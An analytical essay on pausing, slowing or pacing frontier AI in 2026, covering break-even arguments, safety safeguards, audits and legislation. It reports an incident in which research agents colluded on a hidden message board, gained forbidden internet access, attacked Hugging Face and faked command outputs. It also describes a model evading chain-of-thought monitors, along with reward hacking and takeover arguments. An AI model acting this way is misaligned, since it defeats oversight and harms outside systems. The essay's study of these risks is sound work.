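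Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has more reason than most people to want AI to advance quickly. She explained why she doesn't in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026. At 20 she learned that she carries a mutation that makes breast and ovarian cancer much more likely. Her mother, who also carries it, had breast cancer at 45. Pierson is now 35 and recently had her ovaries removed. One in four women with her mutation develops breast cancer by 40.

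Around the time she learned of the mutation, she met Amodei, then a cancer researcher at Stanford, and he became her mentor. He now predicts that AI could cut cancer deaths by 95 per cent. Pierson doubts it will do so soon enough to help her. AI learns quickly in chess, mathematics and programming because it can experiment freely and see the results immediately, but nobody can experiment freely on cancer patients. Like Aguirre, she thinks researchers have not yet made full use of the AI they have.

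She is nevertheless certain that AI will contribute to a cure, and she would welcome more powerful models if that were all they did. She objects that they also affect everything else, faster than institutions can respond. She describes how Anthropic released its model Fable 5 but at first stopped it from answering most basic biology questions, for fear of bioweapons. This made it less useful for cancer research than weaker models. Within days the American government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely.

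Pierson's personal stake makes her sincerity hard to question, but it adds little to her argument. If AI is unlikely to cure cancer soon, she loses less from a slower pace than her essay's title suggests. If it is likely to, she is also accepting a risk for other patients, including people who already have cancer and may judge differently. Bostrom's point about the sick and the old applies directly to them. The Fable 5 episode is ambiguous. It shows institutions struggling to keep up, but the precaution made the model useless to cancer researchers, and a longer halt would withhold more from them.

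Her doubts affect the break-even calculation. Cancer causes about a sixth of deaths worldwide, so delaying even a complete cure by a year would lead to the deaths of only about 0.12 per cent of the population. For AI to halve deaths, it would also have to prevent many of those from heart disease, infection and ageing. A halt would forgo only the benefits that need better frontier models. Both points lower the threshold, making a delay easier to justify. On the other side, the calculation leaves out the suffering that cures would relieve. It also leaves out harm from AI that kills nobody. A writer in The Argument is not fully persuaded that AI could cause extinction but thinks its risks to jobs and education are still greater than those of any earlier technology.

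### Whether a pause would ever end

All these calculations hold only if the delay ends. If a pause became permanent, people would lose the benefits entirely, and the size of the benefits would no longer cancel out of the comparison. On Bostrom's assumption of 1,400 extra years, a person now alive would lose about 97 per cent of the life they could have had if superintelligence were never built, which is nearly as bad as dying at once. A 5 per cent chance that a pause never ends would therefore offset a fall of almost 5 percentage points in the risk of extinction, far more than the deaths from a single year of delay would offset. Bostrom includes this among the dangers of a pause, because a short moratorium could become a ban, or governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent.

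wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever*, have, gives an economic reason to expect this. On this account two things drive AI forward, the steady improvement of computer chips and the rapid growth of investment. Investment depends on momentum and on the mood of the markets, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a period when money and interest dry up. Progress would then depend on chips alone, and restarting would be hard.

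Even if investors did leave, AI development would be more likely to restart slowly than to stop permanently. AI research lost funding in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, and recovered both times. If chips kept improving during a pause, as wolajacy expects, training would get cheaper every year, so fewer investors would have to return. But cheaper training creates the opposite danger, which Bostrom mentions, that developers could resume with so much computing power that AI advances faster than it would have without the pause.

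In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), a list of quickly written points, Katja Grace argues that a pause in AI development is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry that it will to somebody on fire who won't let her put the flames out, in case they can never get warm again. If AI is so valuable, she writes, "you're probably not going to forget about it". She also thinks the worry assumes that people today should make the decision because they are much better able to act than people in the future will be. She considers the harm from regulating AI too much tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little.

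Grace is surely right that nobody would forget AI, but societies can hold a technology back for decades without forgetting it, as they did with nuclear power and strep A vaccines, both on her earlier list. For many people now alive, a halt that long would in effect be permanent, because they would die before it ended. Her reply is therefore more convincing to someone who cares about all future generations, and so sees 50 years as a short time, than to someone who cares only about people alive today.

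The rules of a pause affect how likely it is to last too long. The MIRI draft has no end date. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving proposes almost the opposite for a company that pauses alone. The company would resume training if others did not follow, and in the meantime its researchers would work on alignment and products. It would keep its staff and income, which addresses much of the worry about an AI winter. Governments could similarly let an international halt expire after a few years unless they voted to renew it. This would keep the halt from continuing only because nobody dared to end it, but a single government that wanted to race could end it by refusing to renew, whether or not AI had become safe.

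## How safety work is meant to reduce the risk, and what it has achieved

Campaigning for a halt to AI development can be worthwhile even if a halt is unlikely, though people who think that nobody can stop development often conclude that effort should go into making it safe. Whether campaigning or safety work does more good depends on how dangerous continued development is, and on how much the danger or the chance of a halt would change with extra work.

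### Safety work or a campaign for a halt

Let r be the chance of catastrophe if development continues, and h the chance of a halt. If a halt removes the danger completely, the total chance of catastrophe is (1 − h) × r. Safety work that cuts r by one percentage point lowers this total by (1 − h) percentage points, since the work makes no difference if a halt happens. A campaign that makes a halt more likely lowers the total by r times the rise in h.

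If h is 5 per cent, cutting r by one point is worth 0.95 points. With r at 10 per cent, a campaign has to raise h by 9.5 points to do as much good, because 9.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. With r at 50 per cent, it has to raise h by only 1.9 points. The table gives the rise in h, in percentage points, that matches a one-point cut in r:

| Chance of catastrophe (r) | If h is 0.1% | If h is 5% | If h is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
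| 10% | 10.0 | 9.5 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 5.0 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The first two columns are almost the same, so it hardly matters whether a halt is unlikely or extremely unlikely. The claim that a halt is infeasible supports safety work only if it means that no campaign could raise h by much.

The table also assumes that safety work removes a fixed number of points. If it instead removes a tenth of the risk, the comparison with campaigning no longer depends on r. Safety work then removes one point when r is 10 per cent and five when r is 50 per cent, and in both cases a campaign has to raise h by 9.5 points to match it. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous should therefore prefer campaigning only if they also doubt that safety work can remove much of the danger, and many people who want a halt hold both views.

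These calculations leave out the benefits that a halt would delay. They also treat effort as interchangeable, although a good alignment researcher may be a poor lobbyist.

### How the safeguards should work

Alignment research tries to give a model the right aims. Developers train a model partly by rewarding it for good results, but it may learn to collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In one well-known example, an AI system playing a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets repeatedly for points and never finished the race. Researchers look for such failures, change the training to remove them, and study the internal workings of models to see what the models have learned.

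Testing is meant to catch problems that remain after training. Before a training run, a developer can estimate what the new model might be able to do and prepare the security it would need, although nobody can predict a model's abilities reliably. Before release, testers try to find out whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into computers, and whether it cheats or ignores its instructions.

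Other safeguards limit the damage a dangerous model can do. Programs called classifiers screen users' requests and the model's answers, and block content such as help with bioweapons. They can also block harmless work, as cancer researchers found when Anthropic's Fable 5 refused most questions about biology. Monitoring programs check what AI agents are doing, and sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) keep agents away from the internet and other systems.

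A company under commercial pressure may test too little or explain away a bad result, so outside auditors should check its work. Binding rules should make careless companies take the same precautions as careful ones, and can let a government block a dangerous model. Where there are no such rules, Amodei hopes the race to the top will spread good practice.

Several imperfect safeguards can be very effective together. If training, testing and monitoring each miss a tenth of dangerous failures, and their misses are independent, only one failure in a thousand gets past all three. But if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the testers will miss the problem, and the developer may then decide that the model needs little monitoring. The same behavior has then undermined both testing and monitoring, so multiplying the miss rates greatly understates the risk.

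People who favour technological progress have their own reasons to support AI safety work. One is that progress has included making technology safer. The first cars had no seat belts, early X-ray technicians lost hands to radiation, and companies sold drugs without testing them. Engineers and doctors made all of these safer, but mostly after people had been hurt. Society now expects tests in advance, and on this view safety work is as much a part of progress in AI as seat belts were of progress in cars. Another reason is political. A worried public will want something done, and if nobody offers a plan that lets development continue, governments may regulate AI as strictly as they regulated nuclear power.

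The comparison with cars works well for AI accidents that people survive and learn from, but much less well for a loss of control that nobody can reverse, because there would be no later chance to add the missing safeguards.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack in July 2026 was a survivable accident in which several safeguards failed at once. OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model could hack software. It used fewer safeguards than it does on the models it offers customers, because it wanted to see what the model could do. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's account of the attack.

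The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. They were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal server. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 per cent were among those 198. They also got access to the internet.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had found a way to cheat on the test within hours. But they had read a paper about it and expected the automatic grader to reject answers found by cheating, so they attacked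 Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check for cheating, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

Some agents refused to take part. One wrote that breaking into Hugging Face was "clearly unethical". Another wrote that it should not harm real systems, then carried on after a fellow agent posted "GO". The agents' training had evidently taught them something about right and wrong, but some of them ignored it when another agent told them to proceed. Greenblatt also found that agents had deliberately faked the output of a command in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. The fakes he saw were easy to notice, and agents rarely seemed to him to be trying to deceive people.

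OpenAI puts much of the blame on its failure to use safeguards it already had. Its programs for monitoring agents' reasoning were not running during these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get.

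If this is right, the incident is encouraging in one respect, because OpenAI already had tools that would have prevented it or caught it early. But OpenAI tested its monitors afterwards, when it knew what to look for, and the next incident may look different. METR and Redwood did not check OpenAI's claims, because their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards.

The company also failed to act on what its staff saw. A team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. When the agents' activity crashed the server in early July, the security team rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the board. The people in charge did not know what the board was for, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed warnings. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three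 days before OpenAI's own monitoring led the company to investigate.

These events fit well with Amodei's claim that safety depends on the choices developers make, and with the worry that a company in a race will make some of those choices badly. The attack also arose from a test done before the model's release, so a law that requires tests only before release would not have prevented it.

OpenAI has since begun training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents. It now requires that the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored in all training and tests where they use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls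 alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Less than a month after OpenAI published its account, another of its agents gained unauthorised access to the internet.

### Monitoring what a model is thinking

OpenAI's monitors rely on a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes in ordinary language while working on a task. In July the agents wrote openly about cheating and breaking into servers, so investigators could reconstruct their reasons for joining the attack. The method works only while models keep writing down the relevant reasoning.

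GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, does this less reliably. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's safety document, which reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". In one test, Astra sometimes wrote disproportionately short notes when testers merely told it that a monitor was present.

One possible cause is Astra's design. The model passes information through some of its layers repeatedly, so part of its reasoning stays in numbers that people cannot read (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said that press coverage of the design had caused undue alarm, because the company had limited its use of this method. But other developers may go further if the method makes models cheaper or more capable.

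OpenAI acknowledges that Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to try. The researchers found no sign that it hid its reasoning inside unrelated text, and they think evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, is still "deeply worried" by the trend. He wrote in a post quoted by The Stack that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now".

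OpenAI nevertheless calls Astra its most aligned model. After the July attack, the company built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards customers' models have, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none.

That would be a large improvement, but Astra can often tell when it is being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute also got a very different result in its own simulations, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, an early version of Astra completed attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the increase may reflect greater hacking skill, which a model needs to complete an attack, but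 the result still counts against the idea that OpenAI's new training has solved the problem in general.

### AI systems that do alignment research

If AI speeds up its own development, human researchers may be too slow to keep it safe. One proposed answer is to have AI do the safety research as well. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which Claude tried to correct ten kinds of alignment failure in other models, including deception, flattery, and obeying users who trick a model into ignoring its rules.

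Claude proposed a change to a model's training, tested the result and tried again. It found fixes for all ten failures, and none of the fixes made the models less capable. On deception, its best method closed 85 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while methods from experienced human researchers closed 20 per cent. If a model started with 60 points out of 100, for example, Claude's method would bring it to 94 and the researchers' methods to 68.

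Claude might merely have learned to do well on particular tests, much as the agents in July had tried to, so Anthropic also checked the fixes on tests it had withheld from Claude and with a tool that simulates long conversations with a hostile user. The fixes still worked, including on a larger model. That model was 4.7 times the size of those Claude had practised on, according to Anthropic's summary, or 4.5 times, according to its paper.

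This is the most encouraging recent result in alignment research, especially because it suggests that safety work can speed up along with the rest of AI. But Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and people already knew how to measure the failures involved. Future models may fail in ways that nobody has a test for. A model four or five times larger is also a modest step compared with a system that far exceeds human abilities.

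Using AI for this work also requires people to trust the AI doing it. A model with hidden faults might pass them on, or recommend fixes that only look effective. People can check the work while they understand the methods, but that will get harder if AI becomes much better at research than humans. A company whose AI can improve training methods for safety can probably also use it to make models more capable, so the head start may be small.

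### Auditors, the White House Accord and the law

METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI for their investigation, and the company gave them about 1,300 transcripts and let them talk to its staff. Greenblatt calls this an excellent precedent. But the investigators worked at OpenAI for only six days and looked almost entirely at one week, though the agents had been using message boards since May and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

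According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of future incidents to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. This would let them look for the cause of an incident instead of only describing it. At present a company can refuse this access, and an auditor who depends on its goodwill has a reason not to ask for too much.

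In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amodei welcomed it for advocating steps similar to those he had proposed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

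Existing laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York require developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework explaining how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and to publish a document on each model's abilities and dangers. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act goes somewhat further by requiring developers of the most capable general models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but the developers can do much of the evaluation themselves.

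In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a stricter American law. Developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. According to The Decoder, a public system would rate and assign evaluators so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient one. The law would also let a government agency block risky models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wanted mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research.

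His newer proposal, in a November essay, would also require companies to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, according to Common Dreams. This would close the gap that the July attack exposed. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their own carelessness, even if they followed every rule. Mowshowitz agrees, and both think liability alone isn't enough.

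In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself. He grants Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning that competition and has told investors of a potential market of over $30 trillion. Karpf thinks regulation can change what companies find profitable. His objection is strong against the accord, which leaves enforcement to the companies. It is weaker against a law with independent evaluators, even if Anthropic helped write the first draft, because legislators can make that draft stricter.

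Such a law may not pass soon. The Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate in November 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. An AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to reach a final vote. But Trump opposes binding rules, and Congress would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override his veto. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, that would require at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. 80,000 Hours thinks majorities that large may exist for narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports.

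### Whether the race to the top works

Without binding rules, companies have to copy one another for good practice to spread. Amodei describes three ways this happens. Companies can adopt safety methods that a competitor has published. They may match a practice that helps a rival recruit talented staff. And when one company publishes detailed analyses of its risks, the public learns what to demand from the others. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, since nobody has to coordinate it, and says it can work to some extent even if the company setting the example isn't in the lead.

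Competition between developers seems to have spread some safety practices. Anthropic promised in September to give independent evaluators access similar to that of its employees, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Five of the largest Western developers have also published safety frameworks, although approaching legal deadlines gave them another reason to do so.

Promises to pause are the clearest counterexample to the race to the top. Anthropic dropped its promise in February, and by the summer OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned theirs, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Some companies said their promise would now depend on what competitors do. A company can publish a safety framework without losing its lead, but it may fall behind if it pauses. The race to the top therefore probably works best for easy precautions that job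 candidates and customers can see, and worst for the burdensome ones that would matter most in an emergency.

The index also grades nine companies. Seven experts assessed them on 37 measures, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

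The companies did worst on existential safety, meaning their plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. None got higher than a C−, and most got a D or less. In the previous index, in December 2025, every company got a D or an F (Fortune, 2025). The reviewers doubted that reading a model's reasoning or looking inside it would be enough, because "detection is not prevention". A developer that detects a dangerous aim still has to remove it or stop using the model.

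The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and its panel includes long-standing critics of the industry, such as Stuart Russell, so other experts might have graded more generously. The grades measure how well companies govern themselves and what they disclose, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that they do not certify how safely a particular model performs. But strict grading less easily explains the index's more specific findings. For example, OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, and it is unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind can stop a release without senior executives' approval. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the July attack or the changes OpenAI made after it.

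#### The objection that safety work speeds up AI

A company that wants to set an example at the frontier has to build frontier models, and this pushes its rivals to build better ones. Mowshowitz therefore argues that Anthropic encourages two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He does not think the first justifies the second, because he considers even Anthropic's best practices far from adequate. He also doubts that a company needs to lead in order to influence others, since Amodei admits that it can do so from second place.

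Safety research has also accelerated AI more directly. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues published a way to train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. This helped with an alignment problem, because people can often recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it. But research that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it a better product. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose success drew enormous investment into the field.

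Amodei acknowledges this tension but believes the overall risk is lower than if Anthropic did not exist. Defenders can add that if careful people left the field, others would still build frontier AI, with fewer safety researchers among them. Nobody can test this, because we can't observe what would have happened without Anthropic. The objection also applies most to safety work that makes models much more capable, such as better methods of training them to follow instructions. Somebody who accepts it could still support independent audits, better security and tests for dangerous abilities, which do little to increase a model's capabilities.

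### Whether alignment can be solved in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that current methods have almost no chance of making superintelligence safe. Their argument, in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has roughly four steps. Developers train an AI until it behaves well rather than writing its aims into it, so they cannot be sure what aims it has acquired. Aims that produce good behaviour in training may lead the AI to act very differently once it has more power. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without people who can switch the AI off. Once an AI can overpower humanity, people cannot correct their mistakes, so methods tested on weaker systems must work the first time on a much stronger one.

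In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei replies that such arguments mistake a vague theory about incentives for proof. He thinks they wrongly assume an AI that single-mindedly pursues a narrow goal, whereas real models are psychologically more complex. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes Yudkowsky's answer that power would be just as useful to an AI with a hundred goals as to an AI with one. Yudkowsky says he uses examples with one goal because they are easier to explain.

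Yudkowsky is right about that, but it does not settle the dispute, because Amodei argues more broadly that nobody has shown that training will produce AI with dangerous, lasting aims. The attack on Hugging Face offers some evidence for both sides. Some agents abandoned their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might help the group later, which resembles the third step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. But other agents refused to join in, and OpenAI could still shut all of them down. The last step of the argument remains untested, and a failed test would itself be the catastrophe that safety work is meant to prevent.

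Amodei accepts a more moderate version of the worry, that some models will be capable, persistent and destructive. He also doubts that good AI systems can be relied on to keep bad ones in check, because companies train their models in similar ways, so the models may fail together. Having many careful developers may therefore provide less independent protection than hoped.

Some critics go further and argue that safety research does harm. Tamlyn Hunt made this case in *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, a Scientific American article written after OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023. He argued that people cannot fully understand or predict advanced AI, so no solution is certain to work, and a superintelligence would exploit the smallest gap. In his view, safety research mainly gives developers an excuse to carry on in the belief that somebody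 will find a solution in time.

Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment work, told Hunt that nothing is perfect, only "good enough" or "not good enough". That is a fair reply to those who demand certainty, since people accept imperfect safety in aircraft and medicine. But when Hunt asked what would happen if AI began to improve itself explosively before there was a strong solution, Leike answered, "You already know the answer to this question." Hunt wondered if that explosion had already begun in late 2023, but it had not, and researchers have since had three more years to work on the problem.

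The harm from false comfort depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose safety work cuts r by one percentage point but, by reassuring people, lowers the chance of a halt from 5 to 2 per cent. If r was 50 per cent, the total chance of catastrophe rises from 47.5 to 48.0 per cent, so the work does more harm than good. If r was 10 per cent, the total falls from 9.5 to 8.8 per cent, so the work is worthwhile. Safety research can also alarm people, which may make a halt more likely. The investigation of the July attack gave the public a detailed account of what AI agents had done, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot".

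Hunt drew much of his pessimism from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who nevertheless thinks that safety research is better than nothing. Yampolskiy guessed that it might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1 to 2 per cent, while Hunt thought a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion more likely, though neither figure comes from a measurement. If Yampolskiy is right, r falls from 99 to 98 per cent, and a campaign has to raise the chance of a halt by about one percentage point to do as much good. If Hunt is right, almost any campaign would do more good than safety research.

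Lifland and Christiano think alignment research can succeed, but want it to have more time. In their view, the speed of AI development matters as much as the quality of the research. A method that takes ten years to develop won't help if superintelligence arrives in three, unless AI researchers like those in Anthropic's study can shorten the work or developers can slow down.

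## Slowing development instead of stopping it

Many people who think nobody can stop AI development want to slow it down instead. Companies lose less from a slowdown than from a halt because they can keep improving their products, and alignment researchers still get more time. How much more depends on the method. Most measures that companies have proposed or tried would probably delay the most dangerous systems by days, weeks or a few months.

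### How the idea spread in 2026

In June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had said that democratic governments must set the rules, not private companies acting alone. Within a week, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. The same post lists an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's three main goals. They argued that people need such a system to make enough progress on alignment, but it would also speed up the development they wanted the world to be able to slow.

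In late July, employees of the AI companies published an open letter asking the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down, but did not ask their companies to do so immediately. More than 1,300 people signed, including employees of every American frontier company, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter, and Altman said the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

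Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, read the letter as a claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research and that this would be dangerous. They are unsure about both points, so they recommend preparations that would do little harm if the warnings turned out to be exaggerated.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei went further in September and asked for an immediate slowdown, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and an attack like the one on Hugging Face could be catastrophic with more capable agents. He wants companies to keep training models but take long enough to align and secure each one. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

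He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much as some banks have government supervisors working alongside their staff. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, according to The Indian Express, and could check whether the company was doing what it claimed. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of AI progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. These could begin with a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and might later include a joint speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

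In November, Amodei turned these ideas into five principles for an American law. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block their training, internal use or release.
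- **Embedded evaluators.** The outside access that Amodei proposed in September would become compulsory.
- **A speed limit.** For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models. An agency could lengthen this period substantially.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Once models reached certain levels of capability, companies could train or deploy them only if safety and security had improved to match.

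Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, but may use it for safety work. It has let METR assess its models and practices since October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 additional employees are moving to safety and security projects and that the company has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Parekh says Amodei calls these voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

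### How much each measure would slow AI

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, has estimated how long such measures would delay advanced AI. The first five rows below give medians that Lifland took from the group's computer model of AI progress. The last row gives a rougher estimate from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

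| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
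| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| Cap of 15 per cent on computing power for AI research | Very rapid self-improvement by AI | About a year |

Lifland stresses that the estimates for the 60 to 90 day period are highly uncertain and come from the middle of wide ranges. Nobody has observed full automation of AI research, so nobody can check the model against a real case. The ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the number of weeks estimated for each.

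#### Waiting periods

During a waiting period, researchers keep working with the previous model, so they lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them. If the new model would make them 25 per cent faster, they do as much work in a 75-day wait as they would have done in 60 days with the new model, so the wait delays them by 15 days. If the new model would double their speed, the same wait delays them by 37.5 days.

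A waiting period therefore slows development most when AI is contributing most to it. This fits Amodei's comparison with a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. It also explains why Anthropic's 14-day wait has so little effect at present. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, but most of that help would continue during a wait because the company could still use its older models.

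Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day period hopelessly short. He supposes that Anthropic needs six more generations of Claude before it can no longer stop its AI, and that all progress stops during each wait, which gives a total delay of 84 days. The second assumption is deliberately generous. In the example of a 25 per cent speed-up, six such waits would delay development by only about 17 days. Lifland also wants a longer period, but he considers two to four weeks worthwhile and thinks companies would gain useful practice.

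The estimates for 60 to 90 days are generous too, because they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

Others at the AI Futures Project prefer much longer waits. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies wait perhaps nine months after training a model before using it for AI research. This would also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

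#### Caps on computing power

Companies need computing power to test new algorithms and train new models, so capping how much they use for research slows both. Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power to make AI more capable and 19 per cent to serve customers. If it cuts the share for making AI more capable to about 20 per cent, it can raise the share for customers to 51 per cent.

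A cap is easier for companies to accept than its size suggests, because they could still sell customers the use of their existing models. Anthropic, for example, has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power. Under a cap, it would lose money only if customers did not use its existing models enough to fill that capacity.

A cap also slows progress less than one might expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If each step takes ten times as much, cutting the research share from 64 to 15 per cent sets a company back only about six-tenths of a step.

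Auditors would struggle to decide which jobs to count. Larsen and Dean would count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, but they admit that many cases are borderline. A company could also hide some of its chips or misreport their use. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues propose a partial solution. Companies would use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research. A company would then have little reason to disguise valuable research as safety work, since its competitors could read it.

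Larsen and Dean do not think a year's delay would be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting.

#### Delayed training runs

Amodei considers Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run very substantial. Lifland's model predicts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

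Both can be right because they measure different things. A company that releases its model six weeks late may lose customers to a rival. But its researchers keep working and can use what they learn when training starts, so the company makes up much of the lost time. The security fixes that Anthropic's staff made during the delay have probably reduced the risk more than the extra days themselves.

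#### Blocking models without enough safety evidence

Companies could also be required to stop at certain levels of capability until they can make a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that going further is safe. This is the only measure here that adjusts to the danger, because a company that already has good evidence doesn't have to wait.

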